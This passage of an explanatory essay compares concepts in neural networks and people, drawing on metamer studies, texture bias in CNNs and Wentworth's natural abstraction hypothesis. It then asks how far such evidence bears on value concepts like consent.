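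Other networks usually failed to recognize a standard network's late metamers too, and how well people recognized a set of metamers was closely correlated with how well other networks did. Each network thus seems to ignore some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. This complicates the inference from unrecognizable metamers to different concepts. If such metamers were sufficient evidence, most networks would have different concepts from each other, even though they often make strikingly similar errors.

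People may also have blind spots of this kind that other observers don't share. Nobody can check, because making a metamer requires a detailed record of the observer's internal activity. Feather and colleagues argue that these blind spots aren't inevitable, since changes in training and design reduced them in networks.

People's recognition of a network's metamers also had no significant correlation with the network's accuracy on degraded images. Across 26 vision models, the correlation was −0.16 on ImageNet-C and −0.17 on the 2021 benchmark. A model can therefore become much better at recognizing damaged photographs without ignoring the same differences as people. Nor do recognizable metamers imply good recognition, since a program that simply copied its input would have perfectly recognizable metamers and recognize nothing.

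### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If people and networks do have different concepts, alignment researchers want to know whether the difference will last. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect that it won't. An abstraction here is a summary that drops most details of a thing but keeps those that affect things far away. To predict a planet's orbit, an astronomer needs the mass and position of its star but can ignore how the star's gas swirls. If *X* is the star and *Y* is the planet, a good abstraction *f*(*X*) contains everything about *X* that helps to predict *Y*.

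The hypothesis combines three claims. Most things in the physical world have summaries much simpler than the things themselves. People's everyday concepts, such as "tree", are summaries of this kind. And a wide range of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same summaries, because these are useful for prediction. If all three claims are true, an AI system may acquire many human concepts without anyone having to define them.

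Texture bias fits the hypothesis poorly. CNNs trained on more than a million photographs came to rely on texture, even though shape seems to be the better summary. An animal's outline and movements are still visible from across a field, but the pattern of its fur is not.

Defenders reply that these networks were too weak. They borrow an idea from Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of networks. In his account, very simple models are easy to understand, but somewhat stronger ones can't yet form the concepts they need and fall into a valley of confused abstractions. As models approach human ability, their concepts become more like ours, and beyond that point they may become alien. Texture bias would then belong to the middle stage. Defenders add that people see a moving, three-dimensional world, while these networks saw only still pictures. They therefore expect networks trained on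 video to rely more on shape. Cai and colleagues trained networks on video, but their results don't test this prediction because they compared training schedules rather than video with photographs.

The rise in shape bias in larger models fits a climb out of the valley. In Linsley and colleagues' results, networks became more like people as their accuracy approached human levels and less like them afterwards, which resembles the whole second half of the curve. But a curve that may fall, rise and fall again can fit almost any result unless someone predicts the turning points in advance. And if human-like concepts are only a stage on the way to alien ones, the hypothesis gives little reason to feel reassured about very capable systems.

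### Should shared concepts produce shared failures?

A critic of the hypothesis has argued that if concepts come from the world, people and networks should fail in similar ways. ImageNet networks roughly match people on ordinary photographs, but they make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as labelling a dark, shiny stone a sea lion. Such a stone does look a little like a sea lion, so these mistakes aren't completely inhuman, but they don't suggest that networks and people have the same concept.

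Different failures don't by themselves imply different concepts. Ana and Ben shared a concept but failed on different pictures because their eyesight differed. The hypothesis predicts shared failures only for observers who receive similar information and handle it equally well.

One reply to the critic is that the networks' high-level concepts are simply bad. On this view, they work on ImageNet because the dataset is narrow, while people readily understand the simpler features underneath, such as detectors for edges and curves. The critic answered that if networks merely had worse versions of human concepts, young children should have similar ones. Bowers and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann in which children, like adults, relied more on shape than networks did. This suggests that networks aren't just at an earlier stage of human development, although children also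 learn from very different experience.

Another reply is that networks prefer texture because of random cropping, which often leaves texture as the only reliable clue in a training picture. Its proponents add that a network modelled on the primate visual system also preferred texture, so the usual architecture may not be the cause. They overstate the case in saying that networks reliably learn shape once the crops are more natural, because turning off random cropping raised ResNet-50's shape bias by only about nine points. Others object that asking whether data or architecture matters more makes little sense, because what a network learns always depends on both.

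If the cropping explanation is right, and small crops make texture the most useful summary, then a network that learns texture has done what the hypothesis predicts for its training data. But then an AI system will share our concepts only if its data resemble our experience in the right ways. Wentworth expects enough data to outweigh most differences in a system's starting assumptions, but this doesn't address differences in the data themselves.

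Models' accuracy has improved while their errors have remained different from people's, which partly supports both sides. Models that learned from different data and by different methods now apply everyday labels correctly to many unfamiliar images, which would be surprising if "cat" were an arbitrary human grouping. The different errors count against the strong hypothesis that every capable learner arrives at one best set of concepts, but less against the weaker one that different learners pick different concepts from a limited set of useful ones. Networks also agree with each other much more than with people, but many of them trained on the same photographs, so their agreement may not show that they converged on a concept different from ours.

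As models become more accurate, their errors will be less useful as evidence for either side, because a model that recognizes nearly everything must have a low κ with people, whatever concepts it has.

### From cats to consent

Alignment researchers care more about concepts such as harm and consent than about cats. Wentworth has given a probability of at least 85% that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he is less certain that human values themselves are. As a rough check, he asks whether people can usually grasp an idea from a few examples without a formal definition. "Cat" passes easily. Most people can also learn consent from examples, but they disagree about cases involving alcohol, pressure or age.

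This disagreement makes errors harder to identify. When a model calls a blurred cat a dog, the sharp photograph shows that it is wrong. Consent has no equivalent reference, because it depends on what the person understood and whether they were free to refuse, and these facts may not be visible in any picture. If a model and a person disagree about a hard case, they may have different concepts, or they may share one and differ about the facts.

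A language model is also trained on millions of passages in which people argue about when consent is valid, whereas an ImageNet network learns what a cat is from pixels and labels. This could bring the language model's concept closer to ours, or it could teach the model to predict what people say about consent, which isn't always the same as recognizing it. How often CNNs classify images by shape rather than texture is no evidence of which will happen.

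The experimental method applies to concepts like consent better than the results do. In most of a model's training examples, a signed form and genuine consent may occur together, as wolves and snow did. A test could separate them by describing one person who signed under threat and another who agreed freely but never signed. This is a cue conflict test in words, with the same weaknesses as the image version. The model might answer wrongly because it misread the story, followed an instruction to favour legal documents, or distinguished signing from consenting but gave the distinction too little weight. Experimenters would have to rule out these explanations before attributing the error to the model's concept of consent.
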